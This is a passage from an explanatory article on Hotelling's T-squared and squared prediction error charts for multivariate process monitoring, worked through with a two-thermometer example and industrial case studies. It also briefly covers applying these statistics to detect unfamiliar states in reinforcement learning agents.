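# Hotelling's T-squared and residual statistics in process monitoring, and their use for detecting novelty in learning agents

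## Why do separate charts for each variable miss some faults?

Hotelling's T-squared and the squared prediction error are statistics that engineers compute from many sensor readings at once to judge whether an industrial process is running normally. T-squared measures how far the readings lie from their usual centre, and the squared prediction error measures how far they depart from the pattern in which they usually move together. Both belong to multivariate statistical process control, which grew out of the control chart, a simpler tool for one variable at a time that Walter Shewhart developed at Bell Labs in the 1920s. Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos (2006), in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts*, trace the field to a 1947 paper in which Harold Hotelling applied multivariate methods to a problem with bombsights. More recently, machine learning researchers have used close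 relatives of the two statistics to detect when a learning agent meets a situation unlike those it trained on.

### The control chart

A control chart plots a statistic over time, with limits that the statistic should rarely cross while the process runs normally. The textbook chapter *Process Monitoring* gives the example of a plant that makes 10,000 plastic bottles a day. Testing them all would cost too much, so an inspector measures the toughness of a small sample each day and plots the average. The average varies a little even when nothing is wrong, because of measurement noise, small differences in raw material and many other influences that nobody can remove. Engineers call this common-cause variation. Special-cause variation has a source that somebody can find and fix, such as a fouled heat exchanger or a faulty instrument. The chart's limits are meant to separate the two kinds of variation.

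Engineers set the limits using reference data, which are observations from normal operation. From these they compute the mean, or average, and the variance, which is the average squared distance of the readings from the mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which gives the typical size of a departure in the original units. When readings follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, 99% of them fall within 2.58 standard deviations of the mean and 99.73% within three. A chart with limits at three standard deviations therefore raises a false alarm about once in 370 samples from normal operation. Wider limits reduce false alarms but slow detection. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the customary false-alarm risk of two in a thousand "a purely arbitrary number" in *What are Control Charts?* and leaves the choice to the managers of the quality programme.

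Reference data need to be checked for faults, because any fault left in them becomes part of the chart's definition of normal. *Process Monitoring* gives an example with 25 samples of coating thickness on silicon wafers, two of which look suspicious. If an investigation traces those two to a bad sensor or a misreported figure, the engineer removes them, and the band between the control limits narrows by about 15%.

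### Readings that move together

With two variables, we also estimate their covariance, which is the average across samples of the product of their departures from their means. It is positive when the variables tend to be high together and low together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 whatever the units. In a data set from another textbook chapter, *Multivariate Control Charts*, two quality measurements have variances of 222.0 and 56.6 and a covariance of 103.1. Their standard deviations are therefore 14.9 and 7.5, and their correlation is 0.92.

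Each of the two charts uses only the mean and variance of its own measurement. Neither chart uses the covariance, so a fault that disturbs only the relation between the variables can go undetected on both. That happens in this data set of 20 groups of four observations. Neither chart raises an alarm, yet two of the groups lie outside the region that normal pairs of values occupy.

MacGregor and Kourti (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, illustrate this with invented data on two quality measurements of a product, which have a correlation of −0.94. Every lot falls inside the 99% limits on both measurements' charts, so an engineer who looks only at the charts sees nothing wrong. But a customer has complained about one lot, though the same customer was satisfied with others whose values lay much further from target. When the two measurements are plotted against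 each other, the normal lots form a narrow tilted ellipse, and the lot that drew the complaint lies plainly outside it. MacGregor and Kourti wrote that separate charts were almost the only form of monitoring in industry at the time.

*Process Monitoring* gives a similar example from wastewater. Across 30 samples, the solids content and the biological oxygen demand (a measure of organic pollution) rise and fall together. Sample 8 combines the lowest oxygen demand of the series, 9.0 milligrams per litre, with the highest solids content, 1,540, but both values are within the limits of their own charts.

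Correlations of this strength are common in a modern plant. MacGregor and Kourti explain that only a few underlying events drive a process at any time, and that the hundreds of recorded temperatures, pressures and flows reflect those events in different ways. The way the variables move together in the reference data, called their correlation structure, therefore holds much of the information about whether the plant is working as it should.

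### Two sensors and two points

A small example will serve from here on. Suppose that two thermometers sit on the same pipe and that their readings have a correlation of 0.9. Standardise both readings, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The 99% limits on each chart are then −2.58 and 2.58. Now consider two observations:

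- P = (1.5, 1.5)
- Q = (1.5, −1.5)

P and Q look equally ordinary on separate charts, because every reading is 1.5 standard deviations from its centre line and about 13% of normal readings are at least that far out. At P both thermometers read warm, which is normal for two thermometers on the same pipe, but at Q one reads warm and the other cool. With a correlation of 0.9, a first reading of 1.5 normally goes with a second reading near 1.35, far from the −1.5 at Q. Either a sensor has failed or something has changed in the pipe between the two thermometers.

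The two pairs of limits enclose a square, and the separate charts accept every point inside it, including points like Q. Normal readings, however, fill a thin ellipse along one diagonal. For a correlation of 0.9, more than half of the square lies outside the ellipse that holds 99% of normal observations. The tips of the ellipse extend beyond the square, so the charts also raise alarms for some observations that fit the normal pattern.

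### False alarms across many charts

Separate charts also raise too many false alarms when a plant has many sensors. A chart with 99% limits raises no alarm on 99% of normal samples. With 52 independent charts, only 0.99⁵², or about 59%, of normal samples trigger no alarm on any chart. The other 41% trigger at least one, so operators will soon stop investigating the alarms.

Widening every limit can bring the overall false-alarm rate, the share of normal observations that cross a limit, back to an acceptable level, but it also makes faults harder to detect. For 52 independent charts to have an overall rate of 1%, each needs limits at about 3.73 standard deviations instead of 2.58. If a fault moves one sensor by three standard deviations, the original chart detects it on the first sample about two times in three, and the widened chart less than one time in four.

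Correlation makes this trade-off worse. When variables move together, their charts tend to raise false alarms together, so the true overall false-alarm rate is lower than the calculation for independent charts suggests, and limits based on that calculation are wider than necessary. Serel, Moskowitz and Tang (2000), in *Univariate X̄ control charts for individual characteristics in a multinormal model*, make this criticism of the standard method, which divides the permitted risk equally among the charts and ignores the dependence between them. Wider limits also enlarge the square around the ellipse. With limits at 3.73, the two thermometers could read 3.5 and −3.5 without an alarm. *Multivariate Control Charts* also concludes that, for correlated variables, widening the limits makes charts that already miss real changes even less sensitive.

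### A comparison on eleven sensors

In *Comparison of Multivariate and Univariate Statistical Process Control and Monitoring Methods*, Leger, Garland and colleagues tested how much a plant gains in practice by monitoring its variables jointly. Their test, run in the 1990s, used a laboratory model of the heat transport system of a CANDU nuclear reactor. Electrically heated water circulates through two core sections and releases its heat in cooling towers, and nine temperature sensors and two flow sensors monitor the loop. The reference data came from 75 minutes of steady running over four days, averaged over ten-second intervals to give 450 points.

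One scheme used 11 cumulative-sum (CUSUM) charts, one for each sensor. A CUSUM chart adds up successive deviations from target, so it detects small, lasting shifts that an ordinary chart misses. The other scheme used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few uncorrelated directions along which the data vary most. Two such directions represented the 11 sensors adequately. The scheme needed two charts, one for each sample's position along those directions and one for its squared prediction error.

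Leger and colleagues expected at most 11 false alarms from the CUSUM charts on the reference data, but got more than 600 because each sensor's average reading drifted from day to day. After they widened the thresholds and doubled the control limits, the CUSUM charts still gave 14 false alarms. The PCA charts, whose limits they had also widened, gave six. On 630 new points from normal operation, the CUSUM charts gave 55 false alarms and the PCA charts gave 16.

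These totals somewhat overstate PCA's advantage. All 55 CUSUM alarms came from a single cooling-water sensor, whose chart was probably too sensitive, and ten of the 16 PCA alarms involved the same sensor. Apart from alarms involving that sensor, the separate charts raised none on the new data and PCA raised six.

The researchers then introduced six faults, twice each. Both schemes detected every one, in the times below.

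| Fault | 11 CUSUM charts, two runs (min:s) | Two PCA charts, two runs (min:s) |
|---|---|---|
| Power up 10% | 0:10, 1:20 | 0:10, 1:20 |
| Power down 10% | 3:30, 2:00 | 1:10, 2:50 |
| Cooling water off, all towers | 1:20, 1:10 | 1:20, 0:40 |
| Cooling water off, two towers | 1:30, 1:30 | 1:10, 0:50 |
| Right pump valve open | 0:10, 0:10 | 0:10, 0:10 |
| Left pump valve open | 0:10, 0:10 | 0:10, 0:10 |

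PCA detected the cooling faults sooner in most runs, but there were only two runs per fault, and Leger and colleagues judged the schemes basically equivalent in detection. They saw two clear advantages in PCA. An operator has two charts to read instead of 11, several of which may go off together during a fault, and the model behind the charts gave useful clues to the cause of five of the six faults. The experiment has less bearing on faults like Q, because all six disturbances were large enough to push individual sensors past their own limits. It therefore did not test whether the joint scheme could find a fault that the separate charts would miss.

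### When separate charts suffice

Separate charts lose little if the variables are nearly independent. The joint region of normal operation for two such variables is close to a circle that leaves out only the corners of the square, and there is no relation between them for a fault to break. Separate charts also make sense where each variable has its own remedy. Serel and colleagues point out that an alarm on a single chart identifies the variable to correct, while T-squared merges all the variables into one number, so the operator still has to find the one at fault. They also give each chart its own false-alarm risk, based on the cost of inspecting or repairing that variable. Finally, a plant needs separate alarms for limits that don't depend on correlation, such as the highest temperature that the metal of a reactor can withstand, which is the same whatever the other sensors read.

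### The same problem for a learning agent

A reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward usually comes from a function that a designer writes or trains, called a designed reward, which is reliable only in situations like those the designer considered. LunarLander, a common test task, describes a simulated spacecraft by eight numbers, including its height and a contact signal for each of its two legs. Over many landings the agent encounters great heights and contact signals that are on, but not both together. A fault that switches the signals on in mid-air would produce a state with joint novelty, in which each feature is familiar but the combination is new, as at Q. If the designed reward includes a bonus for leg contact, it would then reward a landing that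 has not happened. More training cannot cover every such case, because six features divided into ten bands each already make a million combinations. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a set of tests for detectors of unfamiliar conditions, includes a fault of this type. It shuffles the recorded values of some state features over time, which preserves the range and frequency of each feature's values but destroys the feature's relation to the others. A detector that checks each value only against that feature's usual range would miss the shuffled states.

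## What does Hotelling's T-squared measure?

T-squared measures how far an observation lies from the mean of the reference data, adjusted for how much each variable normally varies and how the variables move together. It grew out of a single-variable test that William Gosset, who published as "Student", developed in 1908 to judge whether the average of a small sample differs from an assumed value. Student's t is the difference between the average and the assumed value, divided by the average's typical error as estimated from the same sample. Hotelling (1931) extended the test to several measurements at once in *The Generalization of Student's Ratio*. Sampson explains in *Hotelling, Harold* that experimenters often take several measurements on each individual, and that separate t-tests on them would give correlated results.

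Before Hotelling's test, statisticians could compare two groups on many measurements with Karl Pearson's "coefficient of racial likeness". It divided the difference in each measurement by its standard deviation, squared the results and added them up. In *A Generalized T Test and Measure of Multivariate Dispersion*, a 1951 paper that looks back on this work, Hotelling objected that the coefficient ignores correlations. The same sum is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5 for both P and Q, the two pairs of thermometer readings introduced earlier, so it cannot distinguish them. Pearson had published a statistic in 1900 that does include correlations, but using it requires the true covariances, which experimenters seldom know. Hotelling's 1931 test uses covariances estimated from the data, and its error probabilities are still exact if the measurements follow a normal distribution.

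### Testing bombsights

During the Second World War, Hotelling belonged to the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. According to Arrow and Lehmann's *Harold Hotelling*, the group worked on many problems of quality control for munitions. One task was to test sample bombsights by dropping bombs from the air. Hotelling's 1944 report was confidential, but most of it appeared in a book in 1947, and the mathematics followed in the 1951 paper.

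Each bomb missed its target by a range error, along the direction of flight, and a deflection error, at right angles to it. Deflection errors were usually larger, because the crew could not easily correct the aircraft's course in the last few seconds if it was too far to the left or right. The two errors also showed some sign of a small correlation. The testers had to decide which combinations of errors marked a bomb, or the crew or equipment that dropped it, as defective, in effect drawing a boundary around the target and rejecting whatever fell outside.

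Hotelling showed that an ellipse is usually a better boundary than a circle. Suppose that each contains 99% of normal bombs, and that the ellipse follows a line of equal probability density. Normal bombs then fall more densely at every point inside the ellipse than at any point outside it, so the ellipse needs less area than the circle to hold its 99%. A defect that scatters bombs widely will put them into either region roughly in proportion to its area, so fewer defective bombs land inside the ellipse and pass as normal. Hotelling added that testers who know exactly how a particular defect scatters the bombs may be able to find a better region than the ellipse.

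T-squared gives each bomb in a test a single number, and these numbers add up to a total. The total splits exactly into two parts, one measuring the distance between the target and the average point of impact, and the other measuring the scatter around that average. Hotelling recommended a control chart for each part and for each type of error, along with a chart of the total, "one number measuring the general accuracy". A tester can judge the bombsight by comparing the total with one limit, and use the other charts to help find what is wrong with it.

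### The formula

For one variable, the squared distance from the mean in standard deviations is ((x − m)/s)², which can also be written as (x − m)(s²)⁻¹(x − m). T-squared has the same form, with lists of numbers in place of single numbers and a table of covariances in place of the variance:

T² = (x − m)′ S⁻¹ (x − m)

- x is the observation, a column of readings with one entry for each variable.
- m is the column of means from the reference data.
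- S is the covariance matrix, a square table with the variances on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of variables elsewhere.
- S⁻¹ is the inverse of S, and multiplying by it is the equivalent of dividing by the variance.
- The prime mark turns a column into a row, so that the whole product is a single number.

When x includes all the measured variables, the result is the full T-squared. Engineers often compute a shorter version from only some of the principal components.

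For two standardised readings a and b with correlation r, the formula reduces to

T² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

The middle term accounts for the relation between the readings. If r is positive, the term lowers T-squared when the readings depart from their means in the same direction and raises it when they depart in opposite directions. With the thermometers' correlation of 0.9, the two observations give:

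- P = (1.5, 1.5): T² = (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 2.4
- Q = (1.5, −1.5): T² = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45

For two normally distributed variables with known means and covariances, the probability that a normal observation's T-squared exceeds a value c is e^(−c/2). Setting this probability to 1% gives a limit of 9.2. If the means and covariances are estimates, the limit is somewhat higher and comes from the F distribution. About 31% of normal observations have a larger T-squared than P, and only about one in six billion has a larger T-squared than Q.

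### Distance and the ellipse

All points with the same T-squared lie on an ellipse centred on the mean. For the thermometers, the ellipse at the 99% limit extends 4.2 units from the centre along the diagonal where the readings agree, but less than one unit along the diagonal where they disagree. The point is therefore inside the ellipse if both readings are 2.9, but outside it if one is 0.7 and the other is −0.7.

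The square root of T-squared is the Mahalanobis distance, named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, who developed it for comparing human populations. P and Q are both 2.1 units from the centre in straight-line distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.5 and 6.7. Fisher (1938), in *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements*, explained how Mahalanobis's work was related to Hotelling's. Hotelling wanted to test whether two groups differ at all, while Mahalanobis wanted to estimate how far apart they are.

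The choice of units does not affect this distance. T-squared stays the same if an engineer converts the temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, or replaces the two readings with their sum and difference. Hotelling (1936), in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*, illustrates the principle with a person's height. A researcher could record the height to the shoulder and the distance from there to the top of the head, or the shoulder height and full height. Both pairs contain the same information, and a statistic with this property gives the same result for either.

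T-squared misses some points that separate charts catch. At (2.7, 2.5), the first thermometer's reading is beyond its own limit of 2.58 and raises an alarm. But the two readings agree closely, so T-squared is only 7.3, below its limit of 9.2. Separate charts would miss Q, so neither method can replace the other. With two variables the difference is small, because T-squared exceeds its limit whenever either reading is more than 3.03 standard deviations from its mean. With more variables, a single reading can be much further from its mean before T-squared raises an alarm.

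### A sum over components

The formula becomes easier to interpret after a change of axes. The thermometers have two principal components, one along the diagonal on which the readings agree and one along the diagonal on which they disagree. An observation's coordinates along these directions are its scores, t₁ = (a + b)/√2 and t₂ = (a − b)/√2. The scores are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.9 and 0.1, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. For p variables, with λ for each variance, T-squared is

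T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₚ²/λₚ

The three observations then break down as follows.

| Observation | Separate charts | Agreement term, t₁²/1.9 | Disagreement term, t₂²/0.1 | T² (limit 9.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (1.5, 1.5) | No alarm | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4, no alarm |
| Q = (1.5, −1.5) | No alarm | 0 | 45 | 45, alarm |
| (2.7, 2.5) | Alarm | 7.1 | 0.2 | 7.3, no alarm |

P and Q have equally large scores, but along different directions. Q's T-squared is 19 times as large because the thermometers' disagreement normally has one nineteenth of the variance of their agreement. Dividing by the variances puts all the components on the same scale, so each term averages 1 in normal operation.

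### Equal sensitivity in every direction

When a fault moves the process mean, the size of the shift in covariance units is the Mahalanobis distance between the old and new means. For the thermometers, a shift of size 3 could raise both readings by 2.9 standard deviations, or raise one by 0.67 and lower the other by the same amount. T-squared detects either shift on the first sample with the same probability, about 55%. Yen and Tang give the general result that, when the mean and covariance are estimated from reference data, the probability of an alarm depends on the shift only through its size in these units. Zhou, Jin and Jin (2005), in *Cycle-based signal monitoring using a directionally variant multivariate control chart system*, call charts with this property directionally invariant.

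This is useful when nobody knows what the next fault will look like. When engineers do know, it makes the chart less likely to detect that fault. A chart of the readings along the fault's known direction, with ordinary 99% limits, would detect the same shift of size 3 about 66% of the time. With two variables, T-squared's detection rate is 11 percentage points lower because it also covers every other direction.

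The loss grows with the number of variables. With 52 variables, T-squared averages 52 in normal operation and has a 99% limit of about 79. A shift of size 3 adds only 9 to the average. Normal variation in the other directions largely hides this increase, so T-squared detects the shift on the first sample only about 8% of the time. If the 52 variables are independent and the fault affects one sensor, the widened separate charts described earlier detect it just under 25% of the time. Zhou and colleagues cite Hayter and Tsui's finding that neither T-squared nor a set of separate charts is always more powerful when the direction of the shift is unknown.

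Zhou and colleagues tried to keep the advantages of both approaches. They applied their method to a forging press, where sensors record the force 224 times in each stroke and engineers have learned how certain faults change the pattern. They added a chart along the direction of each known fault to a general chart that works like T-squared, and adjusted the limits to keep the overall false-alarm rate fixed. For one known fault, they proved that shifting more of the permitted false alarms to the directional chart always improves detection of that fault. But the general chart then needs a wider limit, which can make unknown faults harder to detect. The directional chart could not make up for this in a two-variable example with unknown faults spread evenly around a circle five units from the centre, where it missed more than 60% of them by itself. The combination is therefore worthwhile only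 if known faults make up a large enough share of those that occur.

Sometimes engineers know only the direction a harmful change would take. *Directionally-Sensitive Multivariate Control Charts in Practice* (Yahav and Shmueli, 2012) considers health officials who monitor several data series for disease outbreaks. Only increases matter to them, but an ordinary T-squared chart also raises alarms when the counts fall. The paper studies two modified versions designed to detect only increases.

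T-squared also discards the direction of each departure. The value would still be 45 if the first thermometer had read cool and the second warm.

### Many correlated variables

Equal sensitivity in every direction causes a more serious problem when many variables are strongly correlated, as they are in most plants. The formula divides by the variance in each direction, and strong correlation leaves some directions with almost no variance in the reference data.

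Suppose the two thermometers had a correlation of 0.999 instead of 0.9. The variance of their disagreement would fall from 0.1 to 0.001. Readings of 0.07 and −0.07, both very close to their means, would then give a T-squared of 9.8 and raise an alarm. At a correlation of 0.9, the same readings give about 0.1. The alarm could be right, since even this small a disagreement would be unusual for these thermometers and might be the start of a calibration fault. But it could also come from a rounded reading or a slight change in how the water mixes, neither of which an operator needs to act on.

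Small variances are also hard to estimate accurately enough. An error of 0.0005 makes no practical difference to a variance of 1.9, but if the true variance is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.0005, that component's term will be twice as large as it should be on every future observation. With dozens of such components, these errors can cause frequent false alarms.

In the extreme case, the variance in some direction is exactly zero. This happens when a plant records two flows and their total, because the total adds no information, or when the reference data have no more observations than variables. The covariance matrix is then singular, so it has no inverse and the full T-squared cannot be calculated.

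MacGregor and Kourti propose including only the first few principal components in the sum. They point out that every component counts equally in the full T-squared, however little of the variation in the data it explains. The last components explain very little and generally represent random noise, so a slight departure along one of them can raise an alarm while barely affecting the measured variables. MacGregor and Kourti choose how many components to keep by cross-validation, which tests how well the model predicts data left out when fitting it. The resulting statistic, T-squared on the scores, responds to unusual movement along the directions that account for most of the normal variation. Unlike the full statistic, it depends on the units of the variables, because principal components change when the variables are rescaled. Engineers usually deal with this by standardising every variable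 first.

The argument for truncation is strongest for a plant with hundreds of sensors, where the last components contain little except noise. It is weaker for the two thermometers, because keeping only the first component would remove the disagreement term, which accounts for all of Q's 45. Because a new type of fault can move observations away from the retained directions, MacGregor and Kourti add a second chart, of the squared prediction error, to detect it.

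## What does the squared prediction error add?

The squared prediction error (SPE) measures the part of an observation that the retained principal components leave out. A deviation confined to that part, such as the thermometers' disagreement at Q, does not affect T-squared computed from the scores.

### Fitting the model

Both charts rely on principal component analysis (PCA). According to *The MVPMODEL Procedure*, part of the manual for the SAS statistics package, Karl Pearson originated PCA in 1901 and Hotelling developed it in 1933. PCA starts from a table of reference data with one row per observation and one column per sensor. The engineer centres each column on its mean and usually scales it to a variance of 1.

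Scaling matters because PCA ranks directions by their variance, which depends on the units. The teaching notebook *Process monitoring using PCA* simulates 500 observations of two variables with standard deviations of about 20 and 0.1. Without scaling, the first component would follow the first variable almost exactly. After scaling, the two variables have equal weight. For quality measurements, MacGregor and Kourti suggest scaling by the specification limits instead, so that a variable with a tight tolerance counts for more. *The process chemometrics approach to process monitoring and fault detection* (Wise and Gallagher, 1996) only centres the data in one example, where all the variables are temperatures.

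The first principal component is the direction in which the data vary most. It is also the line with the smallest total squared perpendicular distance to the points. Leger and colleagues contrast it with an ordinary regression line, which minimises the error in predicting one variable from the other and changes if the variables swap roles. PCA treats the variables as interchangeable, which suits readings from two thermometers on the same pipe. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier components.

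A component is a set of weights called loadings, one for each variable, whose squares add up to 1. The thermometers' first component has loadings of 0.707 and 0.707, and their second has 0.707 and −0.707. An observation's score on a component is the sum of its readings, each multiplied by the loading for that variable. The engineer keeps the first few components, which span the principal subspace. This subspace is a line for one component and a plane for two.

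### Why a few components can describe many sensors

Most components contribute little variance because the readings from a plant's sensors are largely redundant. Suppose each thermometer reads the water temperature plus a small random error of its own. If the water temperature has a variance of 0.9 in standardised units and each error has a variance of 0.1, the two readings have a correlation of 0.9, as before. The component on which they agree then gets nearly all its variance from the water temperature, while the component on which they disagree varies only because of the errors.

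With 100 such thermometers, one component would have a variance of 90.1, about 90% of the total, and each of the other 99 would have a variance of 0.1. The extra thermometers would still be useful, because averaging 100 readings reduces the error variance from 0.1 to 0.001. A score is a weighted sum of many readings, so it can reduce noise similarly. MacGregor and Kourti point out that this averaging can reveal an event whose effect on any one sensor is hard to distinguish from noise.

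A real plant has more than one underlying event, but often only a few. Wise and Gallagher analyse a melter that turns nuclear fuel reprocessing waste into glass. Sixteen thermocouples measure the temperature of the molten glass at different depths in two vertical tubes. The first component accounts for 88% of the variance and follows the glass level, with its largest loadings on the sensors near the surface. Two more components, which reflect differences between the two groups of sensors and changes in average temperature, bring the total to nearly 97%.

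Wise and Gallagher also relate PCA to the models control engineers use, which describe a process by its state. The state is a set of quantities that, together with the inputs and disturbances, determines what the process does next. If a plant has more sensors than state variables, changes in the state appear mainly in the scores, and measurement noise mainly affects the residuals.

A few components can also summarise much larger data sets. *Experiences with Industrial Applications of Projection Methods for Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (Kourti, Lee and MacGregor, 1996) describes an analysis of 442 process variables from a plant that separates a valuable product from a mixed feed. Partial least squares, a relative of PCA that also uses measurements of the product, gave seven components that explained 93% of the variation in the product's purity.

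The retained components can leave out a large share of the variance. The 11 standardised sensors on the model reactor loop have a total variance of 11. The two components that Leger and colleagues kept have variances of 5.27 and 1.65, which is about 63% of the total. A chart of the scores alone would not show the other 37%.

### From a reading to two statistics

Suppose both thermometers have a mean of 60 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and now read 64 °C and 62 °C. The model keeps one component. In the formulas, Pₖ is the table of loadings for the k retained components, with one column per component, and is unrelated to the observation P.

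1. Centre and scale the readings, using the means and standard deviations of the reference data. This gives x = (2, 1).
2. Multiply by the loadings to get the scores, t = Pₖ′x. Here there is one score, 0.707 × 2 + 0.707 × 1 = 2.12.
3. Multiply the scores by the loadings again to get the reconstruction, Pₖt = (1.5, 1.5). In the original units, this is 63 °C for both thermometers.
4. Subtract the reconstruction from the observation to get the residual, e = x − Pₖt = (0.5, −0.5).
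5. Square each score, divide by its variance in the reference data and add up the results to get T-squared on the scores. Here it is 2.12²/1.9 = 2.4.
6. Square the entries of the residual and add them up to get the SPE, which is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

The model is fitted before monitoring begins, so a new observation does not change the loadings or the variances. The "prediction error" is the difference between each reading and its reconstruction, not a forecast error. Many authors call the SPE the Q statistic, which is unrelated to the observation Q.

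### Two perpendicular parts

The reconstruction and the residual are at right angles to each other, so the residual contains nothing that the retained scores could describe. To check this, calculate the scores of the residual itself:

Pₖ′(x − Pₖt) = Pₖ′x − Pₖ′Pₖt = t − t = 0

The second step works because the columns of loadings have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, which makes Pₖ′Pₖ the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

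x′x = t′t + SPE

The squared straight-line distance from the centre is therefore the sum of a part within the principal subspace and a part perpendicular to it. For x = (2, 1), these parts are 4.5 and 0.5, which add up to 5. The observations P and Q both have a squared distance of 4.5, but P's comes entirely from the part within the subspace and Q's from the perpendicular part.

Wise and Gallagher illustrate the geometry with three variables whose readings lie close to a plane. The SPE is the squared distance from an observation to the plane. T-squared depends on where the observation's projection falls on the plane, and its limit is an ellipse there. For the thermometers, the plane is replaced by a diagonal line. If each statistic has a 1% false-alarm rate, the limits are 6.6 for T-squared and 0.66 for the SPE. Together they enclose a tilted rectangle about 7.1 units long and 1.6 wide, whereas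 the limit for the full T-squared is an ellipse.

### Why the SPE does not divide by the variances

The SPE equals the sum of the squared scores on the components the engineer dropped. Because it does not divide each squared score by that component's variance, it largely avoids the false alarms that tiny variances cause in the full T-squared. Suppose a model drops two components with variances of 0.1 and 0.0005. A departure of 0.07 along the component with the smaller variance adds 9.8 to the full T-squared, but only 0.0049 to the SPE, which averages about 0.1 in normal operation.

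The SPE also works when a component's variance is exactly zero and the full T-squared does not exist. In the plant that records two flows and their total, the engineer drops the component with no variance. If the total's meter later drifts, the two flow readings no longer add up to the recorded total, and the difference appears in the residual.

The SPE offers less benefit with only two thermometers. The model drops a single component, so the SPE is the disagreement term multiplied by 0.1, and its limit is scaled by the same factor. The two charts would therefore raise alarms for exactly the same disagreements. The SPE has an advantage when a model drops many components with very different variances. Its drawback is that a real fault in a direction with very little variance also adds little to the sum.

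### How the two charts came together

Jackson and Mudholkar (1979), in *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis*, proposed one test for the residual of a single observation and another for a group of observations taken together. They intended the tests for finding outliers in quality control and assumed that the user knows the true covariances, an assumption they considered reasonable for many such applications.

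Quality control at the time concentrated on a few measurements of the finished product, which can miss important faults. Kourti and MacGregor (1995), in *Process analysis, monitoring and diagnosis, using multivariate projection methods*, give the example of nylon. Manufacturers chart its viscosity, but how well it takes dye also depends on chemical groups at the ends of its molecules. A fault that affects only those groups would not appear on the viscosity chart, though it may be detectable in process temperatures, pressures and flows. Those readings also arrive every few seconds, whereas laboratory results can take hours.

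Kresta, MacGregor and Marlin (1991), in *Multivariate statistical monitoring of process operating performance*, extended the approach to whole processes. They described a "data overload" in which computers recorded hundreds or thousands of values every few seconds but operators watched only a few variables. Their procedure compressed all the readings into a few components, which were then monitored as on a Shewhart chart. They demonstrated it on simulations of a fluidised bed reactor and a distillation column. MacGregor and Kourti credit this work with using the SPE to detect new events that move an observation off the model's plane.

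Barry Wise and co-workers developed similar methods over the same period. Kresta and colleagues cite their 1989 conference paper on detecting process upsets and sensor faults. Wise's group added the link between PCA and models of process dynamics, which helps engineers judge where the method should work, and also applied the method to measurements from the glass melter. Kourti and colleagues credit both groups with the basic method for continuous processes. By 1996, Kourti's group had applied such methods to more than 30 industrial processes.

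### Reading the two charts together

The two charts have four possible outcomes. The table shows one observation for each, including two new ones, R = (4, 4) and (6, 0).

| Observation | Reconstruction | T-squared on the scores (limit 6.6) | SPE (limit 0.66) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.4 | 0 | Neither |
| R = (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 16.8 | 0 | T-squared only |
| Q = (1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | 0 | 4.5 | SPE only |
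| (6, 0) | (3, 3) | 9.5 | 18 | Both |

If neither chart raises an alarm, as at P, the observation resembles the reference data in both respects. The process may still have a fault, because some faults are too small for either chart to detect or do not affect the measured variables.

An alarm on T-squared alone indicates an extreme case of a known pattern. At R, both thermometers are four standard deviations above their means, but they agree perfectly, so the water is probably much hotter than usual. The relation between the readings still holds, and the reconstruction is exact. The cause could be a fault, or a deliberate change such as running the plant harder than at any time in the reference data.

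If only the SPE raises an alarm, the pattern of readings is new. At Q, the thermometers disagree far more than their usual errors can explain. Similarly, when one thermocouple in the glass melter developed a bias, the SPE rose to more than 100 times its 95% limit. Wise and Gallagher note that the SPE can detect such a fault even when every reading stays within its normal range.

T-squared on the scores does not detect the problem at Q. It is 0 there, the same as for an observation exactly at the centre, and it would still be 0 if the thermometers read 10 and −10. MacGregor and Kourti explain that a high SPE means the model is not valid for that observation. The scores can still be calculated easily, but they no longer adequately describe the readings. SAS advises re-examining both the model's assumptions and the physical process when variation appears outside the model.

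MacGregor and Kourti propose that a plant could save space by storing only the scores and loadings, because these reconstruct the original readings closely in normal operation. But when the monitoring charts detect an event that the model does not predict, the plant should keep all the raw readings for that period. If it kept only the scores at Q, an engineer would later reconstruct both thermometers' readings as their usual means and find no trace of the fault.

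When both charts raise an alarm, the SPE is the better one to check first. At (6, 0), one thermometer reads far too high and the other is exactly at its mean. The reconstruction averages the two readings and puts both at 3. From the T-squared alarm alone, an engineer might conclude that the water is hot, even though the second thermometer shows nothing unusual. The high SPE is a reason to check whether the two sensors still agree before accepting that explanation.

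A real change in the process can produce the same combination of alarms. When Leger and colleagues raised the power of their model reactor by 10%, the temperatures in its main water loop rose, which shifted the scores. The water leaving the core also became hotter, but the incoming cooling water did not show the matching rise that the model predicted, and this increased the SPE. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the pair of alarms whether a sensor or the process has changed.

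A new pattern is not always harmful. Kourti and colleagues describe a polymer batch in which an operator typed the wrong flow setting for an ingredient. The SPE and two of the scores crossed their limits, but the mistake came too late in the batch to affect the product. The same mistake earlier in the run could have seriously damaged quality.

Whether a pattern counts as new also depends on the model. If the engineer kept both components of the thermometer data, the reconstruction would always be perfect, so the SPE would always be 0, and Q would raise an alarm on T-squared instead. PCA also represents every relation as a straight line or a flat surface, but many physical relations are curved. For example, the pressure drop along a pipe grows roughly with the square of the flow. If a plant runs at twice its usual flow, its readings can leave the flat surface and raise the SPE even though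 the pipe and both sensors are working normally.

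## Which faults does each statistic catch, and which escape both?

The direction of a fault determines whether T-squared or the SPE responds to it, and its size determines whether the response crosses a limit. To analyse this, engineers treat a faulty observation as a normal one with the fault added:

x = x* + f d

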